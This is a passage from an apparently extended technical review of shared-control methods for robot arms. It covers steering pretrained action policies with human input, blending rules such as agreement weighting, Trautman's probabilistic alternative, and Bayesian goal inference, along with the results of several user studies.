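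Tang and colleagues also used the steered runs to train a small network that replaces the person by producing the kind of noise that had led to success. With ten steered runs per task and less than a minute of training, average success on the six real tasks rose by 60 percentage points. An ordinary small policy trained on the actions from the same runs failed completely. Their explanation is that if the small network outputs a poor noise vector in an unfamiliar situation, the large policy still turns it into a sensible movement, whereas a poor action from the ordinary policy goes straight to the arm.

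### From a drawn line to a movement

RoboPrompt, by Zou and colleagues, lets a person steer the policy by drawing on a camera image. The person can draw a path, mark a point or give a rough direction. A key press specifies a direction in three dimensions, but a line on an image has only two and gives no depth, speed or gripper position. RoboPrompt therefore uses a separate model to turn the drawing into a complete action chunk before the policy refines it.

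The drafting model has 770 million parameters and was trained on 500 recordings of the robot moving around without a fixed task. It receives the camera image with the drawing on top, and a second image with only the drawing so that the scene does not distract from it. The drawings were randomly shifted and resized during training because people rarely draw precisely.

RoboPrompt then applies partial diffusion to the draft, but with a γ that changes over time. A drawn path usually covers more movement than one chunk, so the system has to keep following it for a while and then return control to the policy. If k is the number of denoising steps for the first chunk, d is the increase per chunk and N is the policy's total, then for chunk m (counting from zero):

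γ_m = min(k + m d, N) / N

With N = 10 and k = d = 2, γ would be 0.2 for the first chunk, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. By the fifth chunk, it would be 1 and the policy would act alone.

Because ordinary noise can produce an abrupt change even at a low γ, Zou and colleagues also developed a version that uses flow reversal:

ε_mix = √(1 − ρ²) ε_rev + ρ ε

Here ε_rev is the noise found by running the policy backward from the draft, ε is random noise, and ρ sets the balance between them. The reversed part keeps the result close to the draft, and the random part gives the policy more freedom. In their measurements, mixing the two made the transition from draft to policy almost linear. This also fits Tang and colleagues' unexpected finding that adding a lot of random noise after the reversal improved success.

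In the main steering test, a robot takes bread from a bowl and puts it in a pot or one of two toaster slots. The training data had 46 demonstrations for each destination, all with the same instruction, so only the person's input could specify the destination. Zou and colleagues tested three policies: π0.5, a smaller diffusion policy, and FastWAM, which is built on a video-prediction model. The table shows task progress, which gives credit for partial completion.

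| Policy | Unsteered | Steered to left slot | Steered to right slot | Steered to pot | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% | 99.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 52.3% | 100.0% |

Steering helped all three policies, with about two to five interventions per run. The last column, which Zou and colleagues call prompt alignment, is the share of interventions after which the robot moved in the requested direction. FastWAM has the highest alignment but the lowest average progress with steering. It always moved the way the person indicated, but often failed at other parts of the task, such as grasping the bread or fitting it into the slot. High alignment is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot will complete the task with steering.

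Six people who had never used the system also tried it with π0.5 after a five-minute introduction. They made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often, probably because experienced users could see a failure coming.

Zou and colleagues then retrained the policies on an equal mix of successful steered runs and the original demonstrations. After two or three rounds, π0.5's success rate rose by an average of 15.5% across three tasks, and interventions per run fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, the average gain across the three policies was 21.3%, and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

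Some successful runs were poor training data because they contained hesitations, repeated grasps or long detours, so the team kept only runs that resembled the expert demonstrations and did not take much longer. In a comparison with 20 runs each, this selection gave better progress on all three tasks than a random choice of successful runs, and the random choice made the robot's movements jerkier.

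### Actions the policy would never sample

All these methods rely on the policy for skill, which limits where a person can steer it. The limit is easiest to see when a program only chooses between finished actions. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, draw five action chunks from π0 and execute the one that best follows a path sketched by a vision-language model. If a single sample has probability p of being useful, the chance of finding at least one useful sample among N is:

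P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, the chance is 4.9% for five samples and 14.9% for 16. With p = 0, the chance is zero however many samples are drawn.

The Bayesian formula in Assistron has the same consequence. If p(a) is zero, the result is zero for any joystick command. In practice, the guidance is approximate, so a strong push can move the action beyond anything the policy would produce, but the network then has to refine a chunk unlike those it learned from. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes corrections within the policy's range, and suggest that future versions detect corrections outside it and give the user full control.

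Tang and colleagues measured how much a policy's own tendencies can limit success even when the guidance is excellent. They steered one version of π0.5 with actions from another version that had been trained on the test tasks and succeeded in 93.9% of runs by itself. Steering raised the first version's success rate from 30.8% to only 50%. The refinement that turns a crude key press into a skilled movement also spoils many actions that were already good. Using more steps would preserve the expert's actions better, but also the mistakes in a crude command.

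A policy that fails at a task may still be able to make the necessary movements. For example, it may be able to reach for a sponge and to wipe a surface, but never do the two in the right order. This is probably why steering could help π0.5 complete tasks at which it had almost never succeeded. The person or model steering it supplied the right order for movements it could already make.

Some systems select a sample and then refine it. The method in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) first chooses the sample with the best predicted visual outcome. It then adds some noise to that sample and guides the denoising with predicted touch, for example to squeeze a pipette with the right force. An automatic scoring system takes the place of the person. The method improved overall success by 51% over the unsteered policy on three real tasks, but it still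 has to start from one of the policy's own samples.

RoboPrompt goes further because its drafts come from a different model. At a low γ, the robot can carry out a movement that the policy would never produce, though with little of the policy's skill. Zou and colleagues say this is why they start with a low γ and increase it later. Their bread task is only a limited test of this idea because the policies had learned all three destinations from demonstrations. A closer test was pushing a ball through an unfamiliar layout, which steering allowed the robot to finish.

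The person could draw a line to the cup at the far left of the table, and the draft would move the hand there before the policy took over for the grasp. But γ rises with the number of chunks, whether or not the hand has arrived. If the movement takes longer than the schedule allows, the policy may pull the arm back to the right, and the person would have to draw the line again.

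## Combining the person's command with the agent's action

Guidance and flow reversal alter an action while the policy is still producing it. Blending starts later, once the policy has finished. A short program outside the network takes the finished action and the person's command and mixes them:

a = α a_agent + (1 − α) a_human

Here a is the action the robot carries out, a_agent is the policy's output, and a_human is the person's command, written as u in earlier sections. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the policy's share. If the policy outputs a movement of 4 cm to the right, the person commands 2 cm to the left, and α is 0.75, the hand moves 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 cm to the right.

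The formula comes from Dragan and Srinivasa's policy-blending framework in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), the conference paper that preceded their journal article. They wrote it as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input and P is the robot's prediction of where the user wants it to go next. They also showed that many older methods fit the formula. For example, α is constant for a force field that pushes a robot away from obstacles, and it jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot takes over the grasp as its hand gets close to an object.

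Zhou and colleagues' system, SAPS, blends gamepad commands with the output of π0.5. Averaging works only for quantities whose intermediate values are useful, and a gripper halfway between open and closed holds nothing, so SAPS averages only the six movement numbers and handles the gripper separately. When the person opens or closes the gripper, the policy cannot reverse the change for a short time, up to five seconds on the physical robot.

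### What α can depend on

With a constant α, the policy has the same influence whether it is right or wrong. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes a trade-off in which too little help leaves the person with a high workload and too much erodes their sense of control.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence uses the distance d to the predicted goal:

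c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

If D is 40 cm, confidence is zero at any distance beyond 40 cm, 0.5 at 20 cm and 0.9 at 4 cm. A designer must still decide how to turn c into α. Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid rule, in which α rises with confidence but never gives the agent full control, with an aggressive rule, which gives the agent control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

Eight students used their own arm movements to guide a robot to one of two objects. In half of the tasks, the robot at first predicted the wrong object, and the timid rule was faster. When the prediction was right, the aggressive rule was faster on hard tasks and about as fast as the timid one on easy tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. The exact figure means little with eight people and one kind of task, but it suggests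 that a few wrong predictions can cancel the benefit of many correct ones.

Speed did not fully explain what people preferred. Some chose the timid rule on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without noticing that it had taken over.

When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly moved against it. *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (Oh, 2024) describes this as users "fighting" the assistance, which adds to their workload. But the opposition is also useful, because a program can compare the directions of the two commands and lower α when they conflict, without knowing the person's goal.

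Another option is to learn the rule. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) trains it in simulation with reinforcement learning. The robot has a separate policy for each possible goal, and the learned rule gives the person more control where these policies would move the robot in different directions, such as at a fork between two objects. According to the paper, recordings of past sessions are a poor substitute for this training because a new rule changes how the robot responds, which changes how people steer.

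Confidence-based rules also depend on a good guess at the goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) found that people worked faster with a method that plans for all the possible goals than with one that predicts a goal and then blends the person's command with the agent's action.

### Three rules for a pretrained policy

SAPS doesn't try to infer a goal. The policy already has a written instruction, and the program blends whatever action comes out. If the person isn't touching the stick, α is 1 and the policy acts alone. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for the moments when the person does give a command:

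- Takeover sets α to 0, so the person has full control of the movement.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- Agreement weighting, which they call "Cosine", sets α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

Suppose the policy moves the hand to the right at a speed of 1. The table shows the resulting movement as a pair of numbers, with rightward motion first and forward motion second.

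| Person's command | cos θ | α with agreement weighting | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1, 0) | 1 | 0.998 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Forward (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Left (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.002 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.995, 0) |

With equal blending, opposed commands of the same size cancel to zero and the hand stops. Dragan and Srinivasa give the general condition. If the policy's command is −k times the person's, the two cancel when α = 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1. They prove that the robot can't get stuck permanently unless this happens for every command that the person could give, so a sideways push will normally free it. But if the cup is on the left, the hand may still not reach it, because the policy computes a new action after the sideways push and may pull to the right again.

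Agreement weighting avoids the stall because the person gets almost all the weight when the commands are opposed. Most of the change in α happens when the angle between the commands is close to 90 degrees. The policy's share is 0.74 at 80 degrees and 0.26 at 100 degrees.

The formula also has side effects that Zhou and colleagues don't discuss. The angle between two commands doesn't depend on their size, so when both point to the right, the policy sets the speed. A person who pushes the stick gently to the right to slow the arm will see almost no change, while pushing gently to the left removes nearly all of the policy's share and brings the arm almost to a halt. And because one α applies to all six movement numbers, a person who pushes the hand to the left against the policy also suppresses any wrist rotation the policy was making, even if the rotation was correct.

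### The SAPS user study

Zhou and colleagues had 14 people aged 18 to 37 try the three rules and plain teleoperation in simulation, and 13 of them also did so on a physical arm. In simulation, participants put cups on plates and objects in drawers. On the physical arm, they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. They practiced for three minutes in each new environment, then did each task three times with each method. They weren't told which method was active.

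| Method | Success, simulation | Human input, simulation | Workload, simulation | Success, hardware | Human input, hardware | Workload, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 8.3% | 0% | – | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 100% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Agreement weighting | 75.0% | 42.9% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 46.5% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
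| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |

Human input is measured by the intervention rate, and workload by the NASA-TLX score. On hardware, all three rules had significantly higher success than teleoperation. In simulation, only agreement weighting did, although takeover was fairly close to significance (p = 0.067).

Equal blending did no better than teleoperation in simulation, and its workload score was slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues think this is because one of the tasks required a long movement directly against the policy, where the two commands cancel under equal blending. On hardware, equal blending did about as well as agreement weighting. How well a fixed α works therefore seems to depend on the direction of the policy's error. If the policy heads roughly towards the target, half of its command is still useful, but if it heads the opposite way, the person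 has to use half of the available speed to cancel it.

It is harder to say whether agreement weighting or takeover is better. Agreement weighting had the highest success rate in simulation and takeover had the highest on hardware, but the significance tests compared each rule only with teleoperation. Participants' rankings were split in the same way. In simulation, seven of 14 people ranked agreement weighting first and six ranked takeover first. On hardware, six of 13 ranked takeover first, four chose equal blending, three chose agreement weighting and none chose teleoperation.

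The policy alone succeeded at these tasks only 8.3% of the time, so almost any competent human help would have improved on it. The comparison with teleoperation is more informative. People did much better with the policy's help than without it, so the policy must have contributed something useful, such as the details of a grasp.

But teleoperation was also at a disadvantage in this study, because participants had little practice, saw the physical robot only through a webcam, and had 30 seconds per simulated trial and 50 on hardware. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on ten LIBERO-PRO tasks, by contrast, an expert succeeded in 98.8% of trials by teleoperation and in 92.6% to 97.4% with the three rules. Sharing control cut the time of successful trials from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13, but it didn't raise the success rate.

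In another test, an expert in the same room as the physical robot put away a marker, closed a drawer and opened a cabinet. Teleoperation succeeded every time. Equal blending succeeded in only 80% of the drawer trials, and agreement weighting in 95% of the cabinet trials. Both were faster than teleoperation for the marker, but not significantly so for the drawer or the cabinet. A skilled person with a clear view seems to gain less from the policy, and blending can reintroduce some of the policy's mistakes.

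One test used tasks that the policy could usually do alone. On CALVIN, the simulated kitchen, π0.5 completed 91.3% of subtasks alone and 94.9% with help through agreement weighting from an expert, who gave input on 13.7% of steps. Each attempt was a sequence of five subtasks, and the robot completed all five in 19 of 30 attempts alone and 23 of 30 with help. Help could plausibly improve the results by stopping one error from spoiling the rest of the sequence, but a difference of four attempts could easily be chance.

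### A user who preferred to steer alone

Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia. He had injured his spinal cord 20 years earlier and used his remaining shoulder movement to control the robot with large joysticks and buttons. He had used robot arms extensively in earlier studies.

With shared control, his success rate in simulation rose by 8.3% and his task times fell by 16.9%. On the physical robot, he was 15.5% faster and equally successful. But he ranked teleoperation first in both settings. In simulation, he found takeover and agreement weighting less demanding than teleoperation but equal blending far more demanding, with a workload score of 68.3 against 39.2 for teleoperation. On the physical robot, he rated all three rules as more demanding than teleoperation, which he scored at 27.5, about half the other participants' average.

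His expertise may explain this. He was used to predicting exactly how a robot would respond, but Zhou and colleagues gave him no training with SAPS and didn't tell him which rule was active. More practice might change his view. But they also cite an earlier study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even when this led to worse results. A single case can't show how common this preference is, but it does show that better success rates and shorter times don't guarantee that a person will want the help.

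### Two safe commands can average into a collision

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, raises a more basic objection to blending, which is that combining two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. For example, when a robot's hand is moving towards a jug, the policy might steer around it to the right while the person steers to the left. Either movement is safe, but an equal blend goes straight ahead and hits the jug.

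Changing α doesn't solve this. Trautman points out that if the two weights are similar, the result is unsafe. If the policy has most of the weight, it overrides the person even when their choice is safe, and if the person has most of the weight, they get no help.

Agreement weighting has the same weakness. If the policy aims 45 degrees to the right of the jug and the person aims 45 degrees to the left, the commands are perpendicular and α is 0.5, so the hand moves straight at the jug. If each aims only 30 degrees to its side, the angle between them is 60 degrees and α is 0.95. The hand then passes on the right, which is safe but not what the person wanted. At 60 degrees to each side, α is 0.05 and the hand passes on the left. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both equal blending and agreement weighting can steer an object into an obstacle this way. Takeover avoids this problem as long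 as the person's command is safe.

Trautman traces the problem to the fact that blending considers only one action from each side. The policy might also have a good route on the left, but by the time the program computes the average, that alternative is gone. He proposes keeping all the alternatives and choosing the most probable combination. For a single number, such as sideways movement, his model is:

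p(h, r) ∝ exp(−(h − r)² / 2γ) × p(h | the person's commands) × p(r | the robot's sensor data)

Here h is the movement the person intends and r is the robot's movement. The exponential term is large when the two are similar, and a smaller γ penalizes differences between them more strongly. The program looks for the most probable pair and executes r. The full version covers whole paths, including those of nearby people and objects.

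Suppose the robot has two narrow groups of safe movements around the jug, one centred on +0.7 (right, with 60% probability) and the other on −0.7 (left, with 40%). Each has a variance of 0.01. The person commands −0.5. Equal blending averages this command with the robot's most likely action, which gives (0.7 − 0.5) / 2 = +0.1, almost straight ahead. With γ = 0.1, Trautman's model makes the best movement on the left nearly 400 times as probable as the best one on the right, because it is much closer to the command. The robot moves at −0.68, which is safe and on the side the person chose.

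He also proves that blending is a special case of this model. If the person's command is certain and the robot has only one group of movements, with variance σ², the most probable result is a weighted average with α = γ / (σ² + γ). Blending therefore makes sense when there is only one good way to do something. Assistron, from the previous section, applies similar reasoning to π0.5.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that repairing blending with a collision guard, a simple filter that blocks unsafe commands, creates new problems. In one example, a car must merge into heavy traffic. The driver sees a gap, perhaps after making eye contact with another driver, but the guard classifies the move as unsafe and blocks it, so the car stays where it is. Without the guard, a startled driver who jerks the wheel could cause a crash. Trautman argues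 that his method handles both cases because its planner keeps some unlikely routes into the gap but none into oncoming traffic.

That answer moves the difficulty into the planner, which has to assign a small probability to a bold but possible merge and practically none to a crash. If it could do this reliably, a collision guard could use the same information to tell the two apart. The examples are also thought experiments, and Trautman acknowledges in the 2015 paper that he had run no experiments. His proof that blending is suboptimal assumes that the best result is the most probable combination in his model, so it has little bearing on a robot whose model of people or obstacles is wrong.

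### Testing the alternative in a wheelchair simulator

In *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues later compared a practical version of the probabilistic method with blending. People without disabilities drove a simulated wheelchair through a narrow corridor and a doorway. They used a joystick, a head-array (switches operated with the head) or a sip-puff switch (operated by sucking and blowing). The analysis covers the ten people who completed the course with all three.

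The blending rule in this experiment gave the planner more control near obstacles, with α = exp(−C × clearance), where clearance is the free distance along the planned path and C is a constant the team tuned by hand.

| Interface | Collisions without help | Collisions with blending | Collisions with the probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.00 | 9.40 | 5.36 |
| Head-array | 8.55 | 1.33 | 2.20 |

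Both methods greatly reduced collisions when people drove with the sip-puff switch or the head-array. Neither helped significantly with the joystick, which people could already use well. The probabilistic method led to fewer collisions than blending with the sip-puff switch, but blending led to fewer with the head-array, where participants also liked it better and found it easier to learn. Ezeh and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly overall. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), an earlier study from the same project, found the probabilistic method safer, particularly for novices.

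These results suggest that a well-tuned α can avoid much of the problem Trautman raises in practice. They don't refute the objection, because a rule that gives the planner almost full control near obstacles rarely produces an even average where one would be most dangerous. The probabilistic method should have been as safe as its planner, since it only executes one of the planner's movements, but it still caused collisions. Ezeh and colleagues attribute the collisions to an imprecise model of the wheelchair near obstacles and a map whose grid was too coarse for the tight corridor.

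### Why blending remains common

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes linear blending as the usual starting point for combining two sources of control. One reason is that blending needs only the policy's finished action and no access to its network, so the same few lines of code work when a new policy replaces the old one. Trautman's method, by contrast, requires the probabilities of all the movements the robot might make. A program could reduce the averaging problem by calling the policy several times and blending the person's command with the most similar action, but each extra call takes time or computing power.

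Another reason is that the person can see the result and respond. The averaging argument covers only a single moment. Someone steering a slow robot arm may notice that it is heading for the jug and push harder to one side. With agreement weighting, they can also back the arm away by pushing directly against the policy, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. This reason is much weaker for a car, or when the person has to watch the robot through a delayed video link.

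### Staying close to one party's command

Some methods replace the average with a constraint. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) keeps the result close to the robot's policy and, within that limit, does as much as possible of what the person wants:

maximize Q_H(s, a) subject to KL(π_R ‖ π_S) < ε

Q_H is the value the person places on action a in state s. The KL divergence measures how much the shared policy π_S differs from the robot's policy π_R, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The program can't observe Q_H, so it treats the person's command as an estimate of the direction in which Q_H increases. In the dissertation that develops this method, Oh explains that the robot corrects the person's command more where π_R changes sharply over a short distance, as it might beside an obstacle, and less elsewhere.

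This may not prevent the collision with the jug. If the robot's policy contains only the route on the right, a movement slightly to the left of that route is still close to what the policy would do and may clip the jug.

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy et al., 2018) instead keeps the executed action close to the person's command. Its network uses the observation and the command to estimate how much reward each possible action would lead to. The program discards every action whose estimate falls below a threshold and executes the remaining one that is closest to the command. If the person steers slightly to the left but not far enough to clear the jug, the program discards the movements that would hit it and picks the nearest one that passes on the left. The program never averages the person's command with the agent's action, and it executes a command unchanged if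 it is already good enough.

The threshold plays the same role as α. Raising it gives the person less room to make mistakes but also leaves fewer actions to choose from. Reddy and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it needs an estimate for every action. A VLA such as π0.5 outputs actions without these estimates, so someone would have to train another network to provide them.

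## Inferring what the person wants and choosing the action that helps

Blending starts from an action the agent has already chosen, so it helps only if the agent is pursuing the right goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's confidence rules withhold help until the goal is fairly clear. With two cups on a table, that may not happen until the hand has nearly reached one. Javdani and colleagues instead treat assistance as a decision under uncertainty. Their program assigns a probability to every possible goal and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

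### From commands to probabilities

The program starts with a list of goals and a probability b(g) for each. When the person gives a command u, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

b_new(g) = p(u | s, g) b(g) / Σ p(u | s, g′) b(g′)

Here s is the current state, and p(u | s, g) is how likely the person would be to give that command if g were their goal. The sum covers every goal on the list. To estimate p(u | s, g), Javdani and colleagues assume that people try to keep a cost low, such as the time it takes to reach an object, but don't always choose the best command:

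p(u | s, g) ∝ exp(−extra cost of u for goal g)

A command's extra cost is its cost minus the cost of the best command for that goal. A command with an extra cost of 1 is 37% as probable as the best command, and one with an extra cost of 2 is 14% as probable.

Suppose two cups stand 30 cm ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. At first, the probability that the person wants each cup is 0.5. The person then pushes the joystick to the left. In the model, this push has a probability of 0.6 if they want the left cup and 0.2 if they want the right one. The probability that they want the left cup rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A second push to the left raises it to 0.9.

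The program infers what the person wants only from the person's commands. If it also used the robot's own movements, it could move the arm left, count that movement as evidence that the person wants the left cup, and assign that goal a higher probability without any new information from the person.

### Helping without knowing the goal

To choose a movement a, the program averages its cost over the goals:

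C(a) = Σ b(g) C_g(s, u, a)

C_g is the expected cost of reaching goal g if the robot makes movement a now. The table applies this to the two cups, with the remaining distance in centimetres as the cost. The hand starts 31.6 cm from each cup.

| Movement of 5 cm | Distance to left cup | Distance to right cup | Expected distance if b(left) = 0.5 | Expected distance if b(left) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
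| Sideways to the left | 30.4 | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
| Straight ahead | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Directly towards the left cup | 26.6 | 27.8 | 27.2 | 26.7 |

Before the person gives any command, moving straight ahead is best, because it brings the hand almost 5 cm closer to both cups. After two pushes to the left, heading directly for the left cup is slightly better. A confidence rule that offers no help beyond 20 cm would instead leave the person to make the first part of the movement alone.

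This early help ends when the hand reaches the point midway between the cups, 10 cm from each. Moving 5 cm to the left would leave it 5 cm from one cup and 15 cm from the other, so at equal probabilities the expected distance would still be 10 cm. Moving to the right wouldn't reduce it either, so the program stays still until the person gives a command. At b(left) = 0.9, moving 5 cm to the left reduces the expected distance to 6 cm.

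An exact solution would also consider what the program could learn from the person's later commands. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden, and such problems are usually too hard to solve for continuous movements. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which assumes the program will learn the true goal immediately after the next movement. The program can then calculate the cost for each goal separately.

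Because of this assumption, the program never moves the arm just to find out what the person wants, for example by going to a spot where the next command would be especially revealing. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

### Faster, but not clearly preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with blending in a study of ten people who had experience in robotics but had never used the system. Participants controlled a robot arm with two joysticks and picked up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. Half used blending first. Both methods used the same goal predictor, but blending gave more help as the robot's hand got closer to an object.

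Participants were significantly faster with hindsight optimization (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The F value compares the average difference between the methods with how much that difference varied between people, so these high values mean the advantage was fairly consistent. They don't measure how many seconds people saved.

Participants did not clearly prefer hindsight optimization, the faster method. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), their average preference was 2.9, which leaned towards blending but did not differ significantly from the neutral value of 4. They recognized that they had worked quickly with hindsight optimization, but felt more in control with blending. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of [its] own."

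People who liked hindsight optimization tended to let the robot do most of the moving and gave only enough input to direct it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the assistance. One of them was still faster with the assistance, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean that the person agrees with how the robot moves.

The results were more favourable in a harder task. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues recruited 23 people without disabilities to position a fork over one of three bites of food. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three control modes. They made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite by itself.

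Hindsight optimization led to significantly more successes and shorter times than direct control or blending. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes when using it. This time, participants also ranked hindsight optimization above blending (p = 0.006). Full autonomy was faster still, but it ignored what people wanted to eat. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

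The timing of the help probably explains much of the difference. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downward, had to happen early and was the same for every bite, so hindsight optimization could help from the start. The blending program gave no help for 69% of the time because its confidence was below the required threshold, which it took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach. A lower threshold might have made blending more competitive, so the study is better evidence for early help than against blending in general.

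### What the timing of a correction reveals

In Javdani and colleagues' system, the goal probabilities stay the same while the person gives no input, but doing nothing can be informative. If a robot is carrying a block towards the red hole and the person wants it in the blue one, they may have no reason to intervene until the two routes separate.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of a person's corrections helps to identify the goal. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that put shapes into coloured holes. The robot sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour, and people could correct it by grabbing and moving its gripper. The data contained 3,585 corrections, but the analysis used only the first in each trial.

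Their timing model predicts when a person would intervene if a given hole were the goal. It uses seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it is heading for that hole. A separate model uses the place where the person grabs the gripper and the initial direction of their push. The combined estimate is:

p(g | timing, push) ∝ p(timing | g)^0.8 × p(push | g)^0.2

For example, suppose the push fits the red and blue holes equally well, but the timing is three times as likely if the person wants blue. The odds in favour of blue are then 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, so the probability that the person wants blue is 71%.

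Combining the timing of a correction with the push itself gave better estimates than either alone when the analysis covered corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's path. When the analysis also included corrections made later in the path, adding the timing made the estimates worse than using the push alone. By then, people were often grabbing the gripper close to the goal, so its position already gave the program most of the information it needed. Timing also did not improve estimates made after the person had released the gripper, usually right beside the intended hole.

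This limits the practical benefit, because many people in the study waited until near the end to intervene. Wang and colleagues also tested the method only on recordings. They suggest that a robot could use the early estimate to help as soon as a correction begins, but people might correct the robot differently if it responded this way.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares only the goals the program has been given. Suppose someone wants to open a drawer, but the program has only a notepad and a roll of tape as possible goals. The person's commands fit both badly, with a probability of 0.02 if the goal is the notepad and 0.002 if it is the tape. If both goals started at 50%, the probability of the notepad rises to 91%, only because the tape fits even worse.

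Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, show this failure on a real robot arm. The person wanted to reach a drawer, but the robot steered towards a notepad next to it. This helped at first because both were in the same direction. When the person turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad and the arm got stuck.

One solution is to learn the tasks from the person, since people who rely on an assistive arm repeat many tasks every day. An encoder compresses the commands the person has given so far into a short code for the task, and a decoder uses this code and the state of the arm to produce an assisting action. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder reproduces what the person did next in earlier sessions. No one has to name the tasks, and the system can learn continuous skills, such as pulling a drawer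 open, as well as places to reach for.

A third network estimates whether the current commands resemble any earlier session. The team trained it to distinguish real recordings from artificially distorted ones. Its output sets the robot's share in the blending formula, so the person has most of the control during an unfamiliar task.

Ten people tested the system. On two goals the robot had already learned, they needed about as much effort as with a conventional method that infers the goal from a list. The difference was not significant, although ten people are too few to show that the methods are equally good. Participants then reached for a cup and opened a drawer nine times each, and the team retrained the networks after every three attempts. After three to six repetitions, people needed less effort than without assistance. Training on the new tasks did not noticeably reduce the robot's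 help on the old ones.

The list can also include the right goal but with a slightly wrong position. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was. People could correct the fork, but the program kept moving it back to the wrong spot. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect when a person is opposing it in this way and help less.

### Learning values from the person's commands

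The method of Reddy and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, also works without a list. Its network estimates Q(õ, a), the total future reward expected after action a, where õ = (o, u) is the observation joined with the person's command. The network doesn't explicitly represent a goal. If commands to the left usually come before a rewarded landing on the left, the network can learn that connection during training.

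The agent stays close to the command because people need to see the effects of their input to steer well. The exact selection rule is:

choose the a that maximizes f(a, u), subject to Q′(õ, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(õ, a*)

Here a* is the action with the highest value, and f counts how many parts of an action match the person's command. Q′ is Q minus the value of the worst action, which keeps the comparison meaningful when values are negative. α is the tolerance for the person's choices. At α = 0, the agent always takes a*, and at α = 1, it executes every command unchanged.

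In Lunar Lander, the video game in Reddy and colleagues' main tests, the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with side thrusters and a main engine. Suppose the craft is falling too fast and the player steers left with the main engine off. This command has a Q′ of 2, every other action with the engine off scores less, and steering left with the engine on scores 10. If α = 0.6, an action needs a score of at least 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent rejects the command and steers left with the engine on, which is the closest acceptable action because it keeps the player's steering. If α = 0.9, the cut-off is 1 and the agent carries out the original command.

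The reward has two parts. One is fixed and covers things that matter for any goal, such as avoiding high speed and tilting. The other is feedback at the end of each attempt on whether the task succeeded. In the game, the agent's sensors did not show the landing site, so the agent had to learn how the player's commands related to the site.

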